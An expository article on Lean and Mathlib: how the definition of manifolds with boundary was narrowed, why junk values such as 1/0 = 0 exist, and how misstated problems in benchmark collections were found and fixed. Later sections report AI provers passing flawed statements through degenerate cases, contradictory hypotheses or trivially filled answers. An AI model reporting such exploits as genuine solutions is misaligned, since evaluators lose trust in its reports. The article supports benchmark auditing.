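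They proposed "curved quadrants" instead. The range would be the set where finitely many smooth real functions are all at least 0, and wherever several of them equal 0, the derivatives of those functions would have to be linearly independent. Over the real numbers this is equivalent to the textbook definition, because suitable coordinates flatten the curves. A manifold without corners is then simply one where at most one of the functions is 0 at any point.

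Van Doorn complained more generally that Mathlib's contributors were using the weakest definition that sufficed for the current theorems, then changing it whenever the next theorem needed a stronger one. He wanted a definition that covered the model spaces known from the literature and little else, and asked whether the existing one had any use beyond generality for its own sake.

Gouëzel replied that a very specific definition makes proofs harder, because the person writing them has too many facts to choose from and can't easily see which ones matter. He was "not convinced yet" that changing the definition would gain anything, except to require unique derivatives over the real numbers as well, and said he needed to see a theorem where a further change was important. He would accept any definition as long as people derived the basic properties first and then worked only from those.

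On 5 June Rothgang summarized the options and favoured the smallest change, which was to add the real version of the unique-derivative condition. This would have removed the spike but kept the snowflake and the wavy strip. Gouëzel now asked for convexity, because he was working on Riemannian manifolds and had met a theorem of the kind he had asked for in April. The main alternatives were:

- **Euclidean quadrants.** This is the textbook approach, and it makes boundaries without corners easy to define. Rothgang's summary listed its biggest drawback as the exclusion of complex manifolds with curved boundaries. Convexity had the same drawback and was a weaker requirement, so Gouëzel argued that anyone content with quadrants should be content with convexity.
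- **A separate, optional condition.** This idea came out of a conversation between Rothgang, Heather Macbeth and Patrick Massot. Mathlib would keep the general definition as common ground, and theorems that needed convexity would ask for it. Gouëzel objected that users would have to type an extra assumption that every standard example satisfies.
- **Dropping p-adic manifolds.** Convexity is about real line segments and makes no sense over the p-adic numbers, so the new definition would have to treat them as a separate case. The same conversation produced the option of removing them altogether.

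The last option divided the number theorists. Kevin Buzzard had always used other foundations for p-adic geometry and would not have minded losing these manifolds if they caused more trouble than they were worth. Filippo Nuccio thought that the groups people actually study could be handled algebraically. Gouëzel wanted to keep the manifolds for p-adic Lie groups (groups that are also p-adic manifolds), so that one theory would relate Lie groups to their Lie algebras over every field. Antoine Chambert-Loir added that Bourbaki's treatise on Lie groups requires p-adic manifolds, and that he knew of no p-adic objects with corners. Rothgang was persuaded, and p-adic manifolds stayed.

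By late June the question was holding up Gouëzel's other work. Van Doorn called the convexity proposal "almost perfect", but noted a small risk that it excluded some complex manifolds with boundary. If that became a problem, contributors could later move convexity into a separate condition. There were no further objections, and Mathlib adopted the proposal.

### How the definition reads now

Over the real or complex numbers, Mathlib now requires the range to be convex in the real sense and to have at least one interior point. Over any other field, the range must be the whole of E, so there is no boundary. The two old conditions are now theorems. A convex set with an interior point contains a small ball, and it also contains the segments from any of its points to every point of that ball. The directions of these segments are enough to determine a real derivative as well as a complex one. Nearly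 all of each segment lies in the interior, which gives the second condition.

The theorem about distances now holds too. To show that nearby points are a short distance apart, the proof in Mathlib takes two points in a chart, draws the straight segment between them and carries it back to the manifold. Convexity keeps the segment inside the range. Gouëzel had a complete proof in his working copy by 29 June (Gouëzel 2025, *Riemannian manifolds*).

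The repair was small. Gouëzel reported in the same thread that it added 164 lines and deleted 63. *Mathematics and the formal turn* says that a community can revise even a library's most fundamental concepts if it is willing to fix everything that breaks. In this case little broke, partly because Gouëzel preferred to work from a few basic properties, which later proofs could keep using whether they were conditions in the definition or theorems.

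One construction did have to be restricted. Users could previously transform a model by any diffeomorphism, a smooth map with a smooth inverse, to get another model. But a diffeomorphism can make a convex set non-convex, so the new version allows only continuous linear maps with continuous inverses, and its name changed from `transDiffeomorph` to `transContinuousLinearEquiv`. In December 2025 two functions for building models also got new names, `ofTargetUniv` and `ofConvexRange`, with the old names kept as aliases. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure, in which an old name works for several months but produces a warning that gives the new one. A theorem that merely assumes a model with corners still compiles without a warning when the definition changes, even though it now covers fewer objects.

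The spike, the snowflake and the wavy strip are no longer models. It is less clear whether the change also excluded anything useful. In September Rothgang said it wasn't obvious which complex manifolds with curved boundaries, if any, had a convex model, and described the definition as "not perfect (but better than the previous version)". Massot said it covered every case that occurs in practice, as far as anyone knew. Such boundaries would be awkward for Mathlib in any case, because the shape of a complex boundary can vary from point to point and Mathlib uses one fixed model for the whole manifold. In June 2026 Rothgang still listed complex manifolds with curved boundaries as an open question.

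### Why correct theorems did not expose the problem

In September 2025, Mr Proof asked in Rothgang's thread whether the change had made existing theorems incorrect. Massot answered that the maintainers would not have accepted a nonsensical result about complex manifolds.

Narrowing the definition could not make most theorems false, because a statement that begins "for every manifold" stays true when fewer things count as manifolds. It could make false a theorem that some strange manifold exists. For example, "some complex manifold is not a real manifold" was provable under the old definition and is false now.

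The problem went unnoticed for so long for the same reason. Mathlib's definition consisted of the conditions that its proofs needed, so the existing theorems were true of spikes and snowflakes as well as discs, and no proof got stuck, as usually happens when a hypothesis is too wide. Examples didn't reveal the problem either, because a proof that the sphere is a manifold shows that the definition isn't too narrow, and would also succeed under any wider one.

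Mathlib's tools also favour generality. Its linters are programs that search code for likely mistakes, and one of them flags hypotheses that a proof never uses. Baanen and colleagues say that this helps users find "free" generalizations. *Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) quotes Riccardo Brasca as noting that after somebody strengthened one theorem, the linter would flag every later theorem that no longer needed a certain assumption. This is useful, but the linter only ever suggests removing conditions, because a condition that nobody has thought of leaves no trace in the code.

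Published accounts of other revised definitions in Mathlib mostly concern a different problem. Gusakov, Nelson and Watt (2025), in *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries*, recommend "stress testing" a definition by proving theorems about it, and their examples show what this tends to find:

- The continuous functional calculus is a way of applying a function such as the square root to a matrix or similar object. The first definition was mathematically correct, but users had to restrict each function to a set that depended on the matrix, and prove it continuous there, before they could apply it. This made even the rule for applying two functions in succession hard to state. A later version accepts any function and returns 0 where the original would not apply.
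- A graded ring is made of numbered pieces, and multiplying elements of pieces i and j gives an element of piece i + j. Written naively, the law (xy)z = x(yz) is a type error in Lean, because one side belongs to piece (i + j) + k and the other to piece i + (j + k). Contributors compared several ways around this before choosing one.
- Matroids generalize the idea of linear independence. Giving each matroid its own type of elements would change the type whenever somebody deleted an element, so Mathlib treats the elements as a subset of a larger, fixed type.

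In all three cases the definition was mathematically sound but hard to use, and people discovered this quickly when they tried to prove theorems with it. Proof attempts show that a definition is too broad only if someone tries to prove a theorem that is false for the unwanted objects. In 2021 Bordg and Cavalleri observed that Mathlib still lacked advanced material, such as Riemannian geometry, that "could stress-test the design choices made". Four years later Gouëzel began adding Riemannian geometry, and his theorem about distances needed the missing condition.

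## What libraries do where a function is undefined

Mathlib's contributors narrowed their definition of a manifold with boundary after it blocked the proof of a theorem. Lean's convention that 1/0 = 0 is deliberate, and most contributors defend it, even though it also looks like something to fix.

In ordinary mathematics, 1/0 has no value. In Lean, a function has to return something for every input of its type, and division takes any two numbers, so whoever defines division has to choose a number for 1/0. Such a number is a placeholder value, which Lean users usually call a junk value.

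The practice is older than Lean. *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?* (Paulson, 2021) reports that Boyer and Moore's theorem prover returned a neutral value for inputs outside a function's natural domain, and that the whole HOL family, including Isabelle/HOL, sets x/0 = 0. Rocq has the same rule for integers. The rule puzzled Tiwari, who had expected a precondition that the divisor is not zero (*Division and Mod by 0*).

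### The values Lean returns

The documentation of Lean and Mathlib gives these values:

- **Division by zero** is 0. The comment on natural-number division, which LeanSearch reproduces, includes the example 5 / 0 = 0. For the real numbers and similar systems, Mathlib's *Groups with an adjoined zero element* extends the inverse to zero and requires 0⁻¹ = 0.
- **Subtraction below zero** in the natural numbers is 0. Lean's language reference describes the operation as "truncated at 0". So 12³ − (10³ + 9³) is 0, although the first number is 1728 and the second is 1729.
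- **A divergent infinite sum** is 0, according to Mathlib's *Infinite sum and product in a topological monoid*. So 1 + 1 + 1 + … = 0. The default definition also requires the terms to give the same total in every order. The series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which a textbook sums to log 2, fails this requirement, so its default sum in Lean is 0 too.
- **The derivative of a function that has none** is 0, according to Mathlib's *One-dimensional derivatives*. The absolute value |x| has a sharp corner at 0, but Lean gives it a derivative of 0 there, as if the graph were flat.
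- **The supremum of an unbounded set of real numbers** is 0. The supremum is the smallest number that no member of the set exceeds. Mathlib's *The real numbers are an Archimedean floor ring* gives the empty set a supremum of 0 as well.

### Why this does not prove that 2 = 1

Many joke proofs that 2 = 1 hide a division by zero. Let a = b = 1. Then a² = ab, and subtracting b² from both sides gives (a − b)(a + b) = (a − b)b. Dividing both sides by a − b, which is zero, gives a + b = b, or 2 = 1.

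Lean permits the division, but the result is only 0 = 0. To simplify (a − b)(a + b)/(a − b) to a + b, the user has to cancel a − b, and the cancellation lemma requires a proof that a − b is not zero. The Lean community's documentation gives the simplest example, a/a = 1, which holds only when a ≠ 0. Similarly, Mathlib's theorem that a series converges to its "sum" requires a proof that the series is summable, and its theorem that the "supremum" of a set is a least upper bound requires the set to be non-empty and bounded above.

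Some laws no longer need a condition. For example, (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z is true in Lean for every z, because both sides are 0 when z is 0. Placeholder values can also put unusual conditions on a theorem. In a textbook, if every member of a non-empty set is at most a, then so is its supremum. One of Mathlib's versions drops "non-empty" and requires a ≥ 0 instead, because Mathlib defines the supremum of the empty set as 0.

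Integrals follow the same convention. In *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*, Axel Boldt (2025), a newcomer who had just finished a Lean textbook, pointed to the book's general substitution rule, which equates two integrals without assuming anything about the function g inside them. Boldt worried that one integral might be 0 because it didn't exist, while the other existed and was equal to 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that a well-made library should have a companion theorem that one side is integrable exactly when the other is. Mathlib has this theorem immediately before the substitution rule.

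### What the alternatives cost

Agda, another proof assistant, doesn't allow 1/0. Its division function takes a proof that the denominator is non-zero, which Agda tries to find by itself (Mulligan, 2015, *Adventures in Formalization 4*). Requiring such a proof goes back to Automath, where de Bruijn soon found that he also needed a rule making all proofs of the same fact interchangeable. Otherwise x/y might depend on which proof that y ≠ 0 the user had supplied.

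Mathlib also has a division of this kind, called `divp`. In Boldt's thread, Jireh Loreaux suggested using it to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)). The user has to prove that 3 and 5 are non-zero, and then that 2/3 + 4/5 is non-zero, an expression that already contains the first two proofs. A page of calculus would contain hundreds of such proofs.

Paulson describes several other approaches. PVS has a type of non-zero real numbers, and even stating a theorem can create side conditions that the user must prove. IMPS has a logic in which expressions may be undefined, but in such a logic users typically can't use x = x without first showing that x is defined. A third option is to leave the value unspecified. Let α be "the natural number less than 0". Nobody can prove which number α is, but it is still a natural number, so α < α + 1 is a theorem.

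A function can also return either a number or a marker for "no value", as in Mathlib's *Partial predecessor and partial subtraction on the natural numbers*. But then every later calculation has to handle the marker. In the thread started by Srinivas (2023), *junk values*, Riccardo Brasca said that people want to write "if a ≤ b, then b − a + a = b" without strange types in the conclusion. Oliver Nash said the best justification for placeholder values, in his view, is that they let the user write the expression first and prove later that the input was good.

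### Hanson's surprising theorems

*Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, by the mathematician James Hanson, collects 14 formally proved results, most of which he has found to surprise and upset mathematicians who don't know type theory. Many are about how Lean stores objects. One is that the third coordinate of a certain rational number is a bijection. Lean stores a rational number as a numerator, a denominator and some proofs, and the third item is a proof that the denominator is not zero. This proof is a function that would turn any proof that the denominator *is* zero into a contradiction. There are no such proofs and no contradictions, so the function maps one empty type to another, which makes it trivially a bijection.

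Two of the theorems are about undefined values. The first concerns the Riemann zeta function ζ(s), which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s > 1 and extends to every complex number except 1. In Mathlib, ζ(1) equals ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. Mathlib defines ζ through an auxiliary function that contains the term 1/(1 − s). At s = 1 this term is 1/0, which Mathlib defines as 0, so the infinite part disappears and leaves a finite remainder.

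Hanson explained in Boldt's thread that the remainder matters because of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of ζ, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. If the remainder had been 0, then s = 1 would have been a zero with real part 1, and some reasonable-looking formal versions of the hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. To rule this out, somebody had to calculate ζ(1) and prove the result in Lean. Kevin Buzzard pointed out that Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis excludes s = 1 anyway.

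Hanson's other example is the partial subtraction that returns "no value". It avoids one junk theorem but produces another, that 2 − 3 equals infinity. Lean builds the extended natural numbers (the natural numbers together with ∞) from the same kind of optional value, so "no value" and ∞ are the same object.

Hanson concedes that the division convention seems to be considered best practice, but he objects to treating the library as an authority. In the discussion started by Chow (2025), *Mathlib as a source of definitions*, Buzzard had suggested that Mathlib should become a "canonical" source for every mathematical definition in use. Hanson called this ridiculous, partly because technical constraints force Mathlib to define some things in unusual ways. His examples included 1/0 = 0 and the "group with zero", which he said ordinary mathematics has never needed. Bryan Wang compared Mathlib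 to Bourbaki, the French treatise, which has its own quirks and is still a standard reference.

In a Hacker News thread about the collection, also called *Some Junk Theorems in Lean*, the commenter Smaug123 noted that anyone who wants a restricted subtraction can define one that checks its inputs and then calls the ordinary one. Smaug123 added that the restricted version is less convenient.

Shreyas Srinivas had made a stronger objection in 2023. Srinivas argued that programmers want the compiler to "scream at them" when they divide by zero, and that if the check is a separate theorem, nothing forces anyone to write it. Johan Commelin answered that in Mathlib people have to write it because the proofs of later theorems would fail without it.

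Both seem to be right, but about different kinds of code. Commelin's argument works for a definition in the middle of a library, with hundreds of theorems built on it, but not for a statement that nobody builds on, such as a competition problem or an open conjecture.

### A Putnam problem with a false formal statement

PutnamBench is a collection of formally stated problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition in North America. Problem B3 from 2017 concerns a power series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … in which every coefficient is 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational.

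The Lean version, `putnam_2017_b3`, has a function f from the reals to the reals, coefficients c that are each 0 or 1, and the hypothesis that f(x) is the infinite sum of c(n)·xⁿ for every real x. It ends with `f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)`.

Lean applies a function before it divides, so `f 1/2` means f(1)/2. As Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) report in *MAESTRO*, whose prover refuted the statement, f(1)/2 is 0. The details are as follows:

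1. f(1) is the sum of the coefficients, so it counts how many of them are 1.
2. Suppose only finitely many are 1, and the last of these is c(N). Then f(2/3) is a fraction m/3ᴺ for some whole number m. If it equals 3/2, then 2m = 3ᴺ⁺¹, which is impossible because the left side is even and the right side is odd.
3. So infinitely many coefficients are 1, and the sum in step 1 diverges.
4. Lean gives a divergent sum the value 0, so f(1)/2 = 0, which is rational.

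This refutes the statement only if some series satisfies the hypotheses, since otherwise the statement would be vacuously true. We can build such a series by going through the powers 1, 2/3, (2/3)², … in order and subtracting each one that still fits into what remains of 3/2. The subtracted powers form the series 1 + (2/3)² + (2/3)⁸ + …. It sums to exactly 3/2 because the powers after (2/3)ⁿ add up to twice (2/3)ⁿ, which is always enough to make up the remainder.

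The fix is to add parentheses, `f (1/2)`. The mistake was in the notation, and the convention only determined what the wrong formula meant. If Lean had required a proof of convergence for every infinite sum, the hypothesis about "every real x" would not have compiled, because the series diverges at x = 1. With x restricted to avoid this, Lean would still have accepted f(1), because f is a function on all the real numbers. But the hypothesis would no longer have fixed the value of f(1), which could have been any number, including 0, so the statement would still have been false. If Lean had left the value of divergent sums unspecified, the statement would have compiled, but nobody could have proved or refuted it.

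### Knowing the convention, misreading it and exploiting it

Somebody who knows the convention can make good use of it. Mathlib has a theorem that if the derivative of a function at a point is not 0, then the function is differentiable there. This is true only because of the placeholder. In another example, from Srinivas's thread, Mathlib records the number of elements in an infinite group as 0. Thomas Browning called 0 "the perfect junk value" here, since most theorems about group sizes involve only multiplication and divisibility, and every number divides 0. Mathlib's lemmas often rely on a particular placeholder, though Buzzard thought that nobody ever should.

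Theorems that rely on these conventions are easy to misread. Boldt said he would conclude from a/b = 0 that a = 0, but the theorem in Mathlib says that a = 0 *or* b = 0. Niels Voss compiled a list of common Lean pitfalls for readers like him, partly because Jason Rute had asked for a document that would save AI researchers from embarrassing errors. The list is now on the Lean community's website. In the thread where Voss (2025), *Documenting lean pitfalls*, asked for feedback, Floris van Doorn contributed an example that could mislead an expert. The supremum of all real x with x < −3 should be −3, but written in one natural-looking way, it is 0. Lean interprets the notation as two nested suprema. For each real x, the inner one is the supremum of x over all proofs that x < −3. If x is 5, there are no such proofs, so the inner supremum is over an empty set and equals 0. The outer supremum includes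 those zeros, so it is 0 rather than −3.

A program that searches for proofs can cause a different problem, even without a misunderstanding, because it looks for anything the kernel will accept. If somebody asks it for a sequence of positive numbers whose infinite sum is 0, it can answer 1, 1, 1, …, because Lean gives divergent sums the value 0. The kernel will accept the proof, although no such sequence exists in ordinary mathematics. A person who found this answer would probably realise that the question was badly stated, but a search program may report success. The refutation of `putnam_2017_b3` used the same convention to expose the error.

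### Checks that expose a placeholder

A reader can check whether the hypotheses of a formal statement guarantee that every operation in it is defined. Mathlib often has another way to write the same claim, one that holds only if the value exists.

| Expression | What somebody should show | Safer form |
|---|---|---|
| a / b | b is not 0 | `divp`, which accepts only an invertible b |
| a − b in the natural numbers | b is at most a | The same subtraction in the integers |
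| The infinite sum of f | f is summable | `HasSum f a`: the sum exists and is a |
| The derivative of f at x | f is differentiable at x | `HasDerivAt f f' x`: the derivative exists and is f′ |
| The supremum of s | s is non-empty and bounded above | `IsLUB s x`: x is the least upper bound |

The approach in the third row exposes the mistake in `putnam_2017_b3`. The conclusion contains f(1), and anyone who tries to prove that the series converges at 1 will fail and look at the formula again.

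If the condition follows from the rest of the statement, it is better to prove it separately than to assume it, because an extra hypothesis makes the theorem weaker. If it doesn't follow, Etienne Marion advised in Boldt's thread adding whatever hypothesis a mathematician would expect, even if Lean doesn't need it, as with s ≠ 1 in the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Meiburg proposed a test file in Mathlib that records many of the placeholders in one place.

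The safer forms can also go wrong. Suppose somebody repairs the Putnam statement by replacing "f(x) equals the infinite sum" with `HasSum`, but still requires it for every real x. The series would then have to converge at x = 1, so only finitely many coefficients could be 1, and by step 2, f(2/3) could not be 3/2. No function would satisfy the hypotheses, so the theorem would be vacuous. The hypothesis should require convergence only for x between −1 and 1.

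## Misstated problems in shared collections

The Putnam problem with the missing parentheses comes from PutnamBench, one of many public collections of formal statements. A typical entry is a statement followed by `sorry`, which a person or a program tries to replace with a proof.

PutnamBench has 672 problems, and miniF2F has 488 at olympiad level. ProofNet has 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks, and FormalMath has 5,560 problems that range from olympiad to undergraduate level. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures has nearly tripled since May 2026, to 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open conjectures.

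Developers of theorem-proving software reuse these collections because writing good formal statements takes expertise in both mathematics and Lean, and because two provers can be compared only on the same statements. The statements also suit reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, because the kernel can check a proof without human help. *Formal Conjectures* describes how a mathematician can submit a conjecture once and have every system that uses the collection attempt it.

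Mathematicians also use the collection to confirm announced results. Formal proofs of statements already in the collection confirmed an announced counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and an announced solution to the Hopf problem. OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations also used the collection's statement, with changes only to details such as imports and notation. A mistake in one statement can therefore affect both a test score and an announced discovery.

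### The Poincaré conjecture without the Hausdorff condition

The Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2003, concerns the three-dimensional sphere. Its smooth version in dimension n says that every smooth n-dimensional manifold homotopy equivalent to the n-sphere is diffeomorphic to it. Loosely, two spaces are homotopy equivalent if continuous stretching and squashing can turn one into the other, as with a disc and a point. They are homeomorphic if there is a continuous one-to-one correspondence between them with a continuous inverse, and diffeomorphic if the correspondence is also smooth in both directions. Michael Freedman proved the four-dimensional version with "homeomorphic" in place of "diffeomorphic" in 1982, but the smooth version is still open in four dimensions, as Lean's *4D topological Poincaré conjecture (Freedman)* notes.

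Formal Conjectures stated the smooth version with the predicate `SmoothConjectureFor`, which used Mathlib's manifolds. Mathlib doesn't require manifolds to be Hausdorff, so they can contain two different points whose neighbourhoods always overlap.

The usual example of such a space is the line with two origins, made by gluing two copies of the real line together everywhere except at 0. Near each origin the space looks like an ordinary line, but every neighbourhood of one origin overlaps every neighbourhood of the other, because both contain small non-zero numbers. Irving (2024), in *ChartedSpace.t2Space*, asked on the Lean forum whether a space with charts in a Hausdorff space must itself be Hausdorff, and Sébastien Gouëzel replied within a minute with this counterexample. According to nLab, an online mathematics reference, the Hausdorff condition is not a local property. A chart describes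 the surroundings of one point at a time, while the condition compares two points that may not share a chart.

Mathlib's own statement of the generalized Poincaré conjecture adds the condition as a separate hypothesis, `T2Space`, but DeepMind's smooth predicate did not.

A construction similar to the line with two origins gives a counterexample to the four-dimensional statement. Take the four-dimensional sphere and a small open ball on it. Glue a second copy of the ball to the first along one open half, leaving the rest of the copy as a loose flap. The flat slice between the two halves is not glued, so each of its points occurs twice, once in the sphere and once in the flap. Those two points have no separate neighbourhoods, because any neighbourhood of one overlaps any neighbourhood of the other in the glued half.

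The sphere with a flap is still a smooth manifold in Mathlib's sense. The sphere and the flap both have ordinary charts, and converting between them leaves every shared point where it is. The space is homotopy equivalent to the sphere because the flap can shrink into the glued half. But it is not homeomorphic to the sphere, which is Hausdorff, so it refutes the statement. (Doubling a single point of the sphere would not work. It would create a second four-dimensional hole, which no stretching or squashing can remove.)

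The same construction works in every dimension from 1 upwards, so the error probably affected other statements too. Google DeepMind's documentation of the file, *The Poincaré Conjecture*, lists a statement that the smooth version holds in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 12, 56 and 61. If this statement used the same predicate, as the description suggests, the file's version of a known theorem was false. Another statement, that the smooth version in three dimensions implies the general one, would have been vacuously true because its hypothesis was false.

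In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built at Meta that found the error. The system, also called h1, lets a language model edit a Lean file, read the compiler's errors and try again until a separate checker accepts a proof or a disproof. They ran it on 236 statements that Formal Conjectures listed as open. It settled eight and found several misstatements by producing short disproofs, including one of the Poincaré statement. A contributor called Deicyde was correcting the same statement at about the same time. Deicyde's version adds the Hausdorff condition and includes a Lean-checked counterexample to the old statement.

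The error made the hypothesis too broad and the statement false. Because the conjecture is open, the lack of a proof did not reveal the mistake.

### Other defects in Formal Conjectures

Moalla and colleagues list the other defects they found. Several come from a slightly wrong choice of quantity:

- Erdős problem 507 concerns the smallest triangle formed by three points of a set. The Lean version used signed area, which is negative when the vertices are in clockwise order, and allowed a vertex to repeat, which gives a "triangle" of area 0. A proof of this version would not establish the geometric result.
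- Green's problem 16 is about a quantity that depends on a number N. The Lean version asked for one answer that would serve for every N.
- Erdős problems 566 and 567 are about Ramsey numbers, which count the vertices of a complete graph (one in which every two vertices are joined). The Lean version used size Ramsey numbers, which count the edges of an arbitrary graph.
- Three conjectures from a collection about graphs, *Written on the Wall II*, used the wrong quantities. In conjecture 100, for example, the Lean version measured the degrees of a graph instead of those of its complement, the graph with edges exactly where the first has none. h1 proved conjectures 100 and 314 after its developers corrected them, and these are two of its eight solutions.

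The Lam–Litt statement had a different problem, similar to division by zero although it contains no division. Its formal version multiplied out a denominator, much as one might replace f = p/q with q·f = p, but allowed the denominator to be zero at the initial point. Multiplying both sides of an equation by zero gives 0 = 0, which does not constrain f there. The repair requires a non-zero denominator.

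Open-ended questions cause another difficulty. To state "What is the largest possible number of X?" as a theorem, somebody has to supply the number, so the collection leaves a blank definition for the solver to fill in. If a prover fills it with "the largest possible number of X", the theorem becomes the trivial statement that this number equals itself, and the kernel accepts the proof. Moalla and colleagues did not count such outputs as solutions. Where they could, they fixed the answer in advance, for example by replacing an open-ended question about quantum measurement bases with the conjecture that the maximum in dimension six is three.

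The maintainers have fixed 291 misstatements so far. *Formal Conjectures* classes 83% of these as errors in translating an accurate and explicit informal statement. Others came from the source. For instance, several attempts to formalize Erdős problem 978 showed that the published question needed more hypotheses, so its wording changed.

The best evidence of how common the errors are is an audit of 100 statements from the collection's first frozen release. Half were solved research problems, and the rest were tests, textbook results and facts about new definitions. The audit combined repairs already made to the repository with manual checks and checks by language models. It found 14 unfaithful statements, which *Formal Conjectures* calls a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended.

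### Errors that survive in copies

People often copy these collections, translate them to newer versions of Lean, correct some entries and publish the result under the same name or a similar one. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* examined five collections in 13 versions, with 10,318 entries in total.

Its main tool was a set of programs that look for known hazards in a statement. One of them, for example, checks each division by trying to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator is not zero, and reports a finding only if it can't. Others search for a counterexample or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. Together, the programs reported 4,833 findings, and 398 of these included a mechanical certificate that the entry was defective.

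Neither number is an error rate. Most of the 4,833 are warnings, which can be wrong, for example when a type that the program does not inspect already rules out division by zero. The auditors labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real defects. Of the 398 certified issues, 199 are axioms in ProverBench, which assert facts without proof. These are serious because a prover can simply cite an axiom, but they are not wrong definitions. The audit also counted some defects several times, because many versions contain the same problems.

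The versions of miniF2F and ProofNet show what happens to errors in copies:

| Version | Entries | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, a Lean 4 translation from 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| The same translation after later fixes | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2, "complete" version | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| miniF2F-v2, "statement" version | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| Harmonic's miniF2F, in each of two packagings | 485 | 74 | 0 |
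| AI-MO's miniF2F, test half only | 244 | 37 | 1 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |

Correcting one copy does not correct the others. Someone who downloaded the 2023 translation still has its 13 certified defects, and papers often don't identify the version used. Even miniF2F-v2, the product of a detailed human audit, has eight certified defects in each of its versions. The two packagings of Harmonic's version contain the same formal statements, so their 74 findings are counted twice in the total. In the table, the 2023 translation gained warnings while losing certified defects, so the number of warnings is a poor measure of quality.

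A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad requires a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and a description of when equality holds. Three versions of miniF2F have the same Lean statement, which leaves out the second part. Harmonic's version restores it but mistakenly weakens another problem, which defines an operation a∗b = aᵇ + bᵃ and requires the value of 2∗6. The older versions define the operation, while Harmonic's only requires a proof that 2⁶ + 6² = 100.

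Formal Conjectures deliberately leaves known errors in its frozen releases, because results on a release would stop being comparable if it changed. Its maintainers correct the errors in the next release instead, so anyone who tests a prover on the old one will still encounter them.

These errors can raise or lower a prover's score. The auditors corrected 20 statements with certified defects. Two provers had solved none of the originals, but after the correction one solved three and the other solved two. Pass rates fell, however, when the auditors replaced ProofNet's weakened statements with corrected ones. If a collection contains both kinds of error, their effects can offset each other and produce a plausible average score.

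Programs of this kind mostly find problems involving arithmetic. To look for errors of meaning, the auditors also gave language models 92 problems with known errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its reports were correct.

### Twenty-two false targets

Li and colleagues tested their prover MAESTRO on ten collections of mathematics and software problems. If it suspects that a target is false, it tries to prove the opposite or build a counterexample, and Lean checks the result. It refuted 22 targets, which came from five collections. Li and colleagues explain what was wrong with each one, and their explanations put the formalization at fault in 16 cases:

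| Collection | Targets | Refuted | Formalization at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 672 | 2 | 2 |
| Lean-IMO-Bench (olympiad problems) | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| arXivLean, June 2026 (theorems from recent papers) | 48 | 2 | 1 |
| FATE-X (advanced algebra) | 100 | 6 | 3 |
| NTP4VC (software verification) | 600 | 11 | 9 |

Many misstated mathematics problems allow a degenerate case. In PutnamBench, a problem from 1974 says that five points on a circle have the greatest total distance between them exactly when they form a regular pentagon. The Lean version described a regular pentagon as five points that can be visited in equal steps, ending back at the start. An equilateral triangle with two corners counted twice also fits this description, but it doesn't have the greatest total distance.

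Other mistakes came from using a correct Mathlib definition for the wrong concept. A problem in FATE-X is about rings that are not division rings, meaning that some non-zero element has no inverse. The Lean version used "not `IsField`", but a field must also have commutative multiplication. The quaternions, a number system in which xy and yx can differ, are therefore not a field, even though every non-zero quaternion has an inverse. They are a counterexample to the Lean statement.

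The eleven software targets are verification conditions, statements that must hold for a program to meet its specification. NTP4VC translates them into Lean from programs written for Why3, a program verification tool. Five of the eleven failed because of one definition. It was meant to define array a₂ as array a₁ with two entries swapped, but it took both swapped values from a₁ and did not constrain a₂ at those positions. The claims that a₂ was still sorted, or contained the same entries as a₁, were therefore false. Another condition failed because the translated library lacked the requirement that a 32-bit array's length be at least zero, although it included this requirement for 63-bit arrays. The remaining three translation errors were a missing pair of parentheses, a wrongly cut slice of a list and a missing equation for a square root.

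In the other six cases, the Lean statement matched the intended problem. Two were deliberately incorrect programs that Why3's developers wrote to demonstrate how the tool finds counterexamples. The other four were false mathematical claims, including one from a recent paper. The paper's theorem guarantees k edges in a certain kind of hypergraph (a graph whose edges can join more than two vertices), but does not require the hypergraph to have that many. A well-known example with seven edges satisfies all the hypotheses for k = 8. The maintainers of arXivLean later removed both of its refuted targets.

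These refutations can reveal only false statements. With its best models, MAESTRO proved 669 of PutnamBench's 672 problems and refuted two. Any statement easier than its author intended would be among the 669 it proved.

### Solutions to easier problems

An early version of CombiBench, a collection of problems in combinatorics, contained an olympiad problem about an infinite word made of the letters a and b. The word repeats with minimal period N, and the task is to prove that certain finite words occur in it. The Lean version defined "minimal" to mean that no natural number below N is a period. But 0 is a natural number, and shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 is a period of every word and no word could satisfy the hypotheses. A model proved the theorem from this contradiction, without any argument about words, and an automatic grader that relied on the kernel would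 have counted this as a solution. CombiBench has since corrected the statement.

A better-known case is Erdős problem 124, which is about writing large whole numbers as sums of distinct powers of several given numbers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, posted on the Lean forum on 30 November, Nguyễn (2025) reported that Harmonic's prover Aristotle had proved the result "all by itself". Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the statement was correct before anyone got excited, and that there seemed to be an issue with DeepMind's formal version.

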